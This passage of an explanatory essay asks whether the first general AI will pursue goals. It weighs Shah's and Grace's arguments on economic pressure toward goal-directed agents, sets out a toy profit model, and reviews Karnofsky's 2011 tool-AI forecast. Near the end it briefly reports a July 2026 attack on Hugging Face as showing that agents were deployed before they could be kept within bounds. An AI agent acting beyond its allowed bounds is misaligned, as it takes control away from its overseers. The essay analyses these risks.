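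Changing the probabilities of the routes also makes little difference. If evolution's share rose to 20% and the share of trained networks fell to 75%, the total chance of goals would rise only to about 74%, because the two routes have similar chances of producing goals.

The figure for trained networks should be higher if we count the software that runs the network in a loop as part of the first general AI than if we count only the network. Either way, a lower figure would make sense for goals that last for years.

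The calculation treats each route separately, but the same evidence can affect several of them. Suppose work on animals and simulated creatures convinced us that solving unfamiliar problems usually requires representing outcomes. This might raise the figure for trained networks from 70% to 80%, and the total by 9 points. That change would be three times as large as the one from cutting evolution's own figure, so evidence from evolution would matter more for what we learn from it about intelligence in general.

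How far lessons from simulated evolution and brain emulation apply to the first general AI depends on what its development has in common with those routes. Reinforcement learning, like natural selection, rewards success at varied tasks, so the conditions that favour planning in animals may also favour it in trained networks. The case for hunger and fear is much weaker, because training doesn't threaten a network with starvation. Evidence from brain damage suggests that knowledge can survive the loss of motivation, so a network might know a great deal without wanting anything. But a language model is not a clean test of whether intelligence can develop without goals, because people who had goals wrote the text it learned from.

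### Will people pay for AI with goals?

Developers can choose what to build, so whether the first general AI has goals may depend as much on demand as on anything about intelligence. Rohin Shah set out the economic argument for AI with goals in 2019. People want powerful AI to help them achieve their goals, and the obvious way to do this is to build systems that pursue those goals.

Shah pointed out that the argument concerns a person and an AI working together. The pair has to pursue the goal, but the AI alone may not have to. For instance, a shop owner could tell an AI every morning what to work on, and the AI could plan only for that day. The shop would pursue long-term growth while the AI had only short-term aims. But as AI became much more capable than the owner, she would have a growing incentive to delegate the long-term decisions too.

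Goal-directed systems can also find methods that people would not think of. Shah's example was the 37th move in a game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts and turned out to be very strong. A program that only copied human players would have been unlikely to make it. Shah thought this was a good argument for goal-directed AI, but he wanted researchers to look for alternatives because of its dangers. One alternative was an AI that would learn how people reason and then run that reasoning for much longer than a person could.

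Readers suggested other reasons people might want an AI with goals. Two companies that distrusted each other might agree to hand a joint project to an AI if both could check its goals. People might also want an AI with fixed goals because nobody could gradually manipulate it into changing them.

Grace accepts that there is economic pressure towards goals but questions what kind of system it would produce. She says customers value goal-directedness because it automates high-level planning. Without it, a system might do almost the same intellectual work, but a person would have to decide what to ask for at each stage. Customers could get much of this benefit from what she calls a weak pseudo-agent, which makes an outcome more likely without constantly searching for new ways to achieve it.

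Customers may also have reasons to avoid AI with stronger goals. If a system that pursues its goal more thoroughly tends to do more unexpected damage, a company will at some point want to stop strengthening that goal. Grace compares such companies to employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how such a limit could arise. Let g be the strength of a system's goal-directedness. Suppose its work is worth 10g to the company and it causes damage worth g². If the company pays for all the damage, its profit is

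profit = 10g − g²

If a company chooses an amount g of goal-directedness and bears all the damage itself, its profit is 10g − g², which is highest when g is 5. If other people bear half the damage, the profit becomes 10g − 0.5g², which is highest when g is 10. The company then chooses twice as much goal-directedness as would be best for everyone. Grace also expects the market to produce more agency than is good for society, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of it.

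More generally, she argues that we don't know how strong these pressures are or how much goal-directedness would be dangerous. We can't infer disaster just because a pressure exists. In 2022 she described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks, so this future looks less likely than it did. But she also described another future, still quite possible, in which many AI systems try to make money or direct traffic, and plan competently, without trying to control everything that might help.

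Training may also limit how far ahead agents plan. Reinforcement learning usually takes place in separate episodes. One of Shah's readers doubted that agents trained this way would care only about the current episode. The reply was that an agent that spent an episode earning money for later would get no reward in that episode, so training would plausibly select against it. This is a reason to expect agents' goals to last as long as their training tasks. Customers who want help with months-long projects will therefore give developers a reason to train on longer tasks.

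### How did the 2011 forecast turn out?

In an exchange with Tallinn, Holden Karnofsky forecast that the first general AI would be a tool that reports its predictions and leaves the action to people. Tallinn asked him on 22 June 2011 whether this was overwhelmingly likely, and he replied, "I do think this." He argued that nearly all existing software already made predictions and suggestions for a human partner. He considered such software useful and safe, so he saw it as the right default and wanted others to explain why general AI would have to be different.

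Part of this was right. Prediction became the foundation of the most general systems, and for the first few years most people used language models by asking questions and reading the answers. These models also did not come from a program that rewrote its own code without human help, the alternative Karnofsky thought the Singularity Institute took for granted.

He was mostly wrong about how people would build such a system. He expected them to work out the human prediction algorithm and run it on better hardware. Learning general intelligence by trial and error seemed infeasible to him because it would apparently need a perfect simulation of the entire world. Developers instead trained networks on human writing, which describes enough of the world for a network to learn a great deal without acting in it. They then added trial and error on narrower tasks. They still don't fully understand how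 the resulting networks think.

Karnofsky also relied on the example of chess. The best chess programs of 2011 used methods that people had written, and he thought this was typical of superhuman software. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which was given only the rules and reached a superhuman level by playing against itself.

His predictions about users have been the least accurate. He wrote that people would not connect such software to an acting agent until they were very confident that it was safe. But within a few years of the first popular chatbots, developers were giving models tools and running them in loops. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that at least one leading company did this before it could reliably keep its agents within bounds. Tallinn had predicted that competition would push developers in this direction, and he had also expected them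 to use early systems to help program later ones, which is now common.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in the original phone call and made a vaguer prediction that has held up well. He suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might produce insights within a few years that would change people's opinion of what intelligent systems are like. Tallinn doubted that such companies would, except possibly Google, and thought neuroscientists and start-ups were more likely to. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models.

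Whether Karnofsky was right about the first general AI depends on when a system first counts as general, and people disagree about whether any system in 2026 does. Current models can work in a very wide range of fields and learn new tasks from instructions and examples, so one can argue that general AI has already arrived if the definition is based on breadth. Marcus's definition is harder to satisfy because it also requires a system to be about as resourceful and reliable as a person. A definition could also require lasting learning from experience, and most models' weights don't change while people use them. The forecasts that Astral Codex Ten describes place general AI in the future.

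If the early chatbots were already general, Karnofsky was right that the first general AI would be a tool. But in Tallinn's summary, Karnofsky also claimed that nobody would use the tool to create another kind of general AI, and developers soon turned these models into agents. If the first general AI does not exist yet, companies that already train their models to act will probably build it, so it is unlikely to be only a reporting tool.
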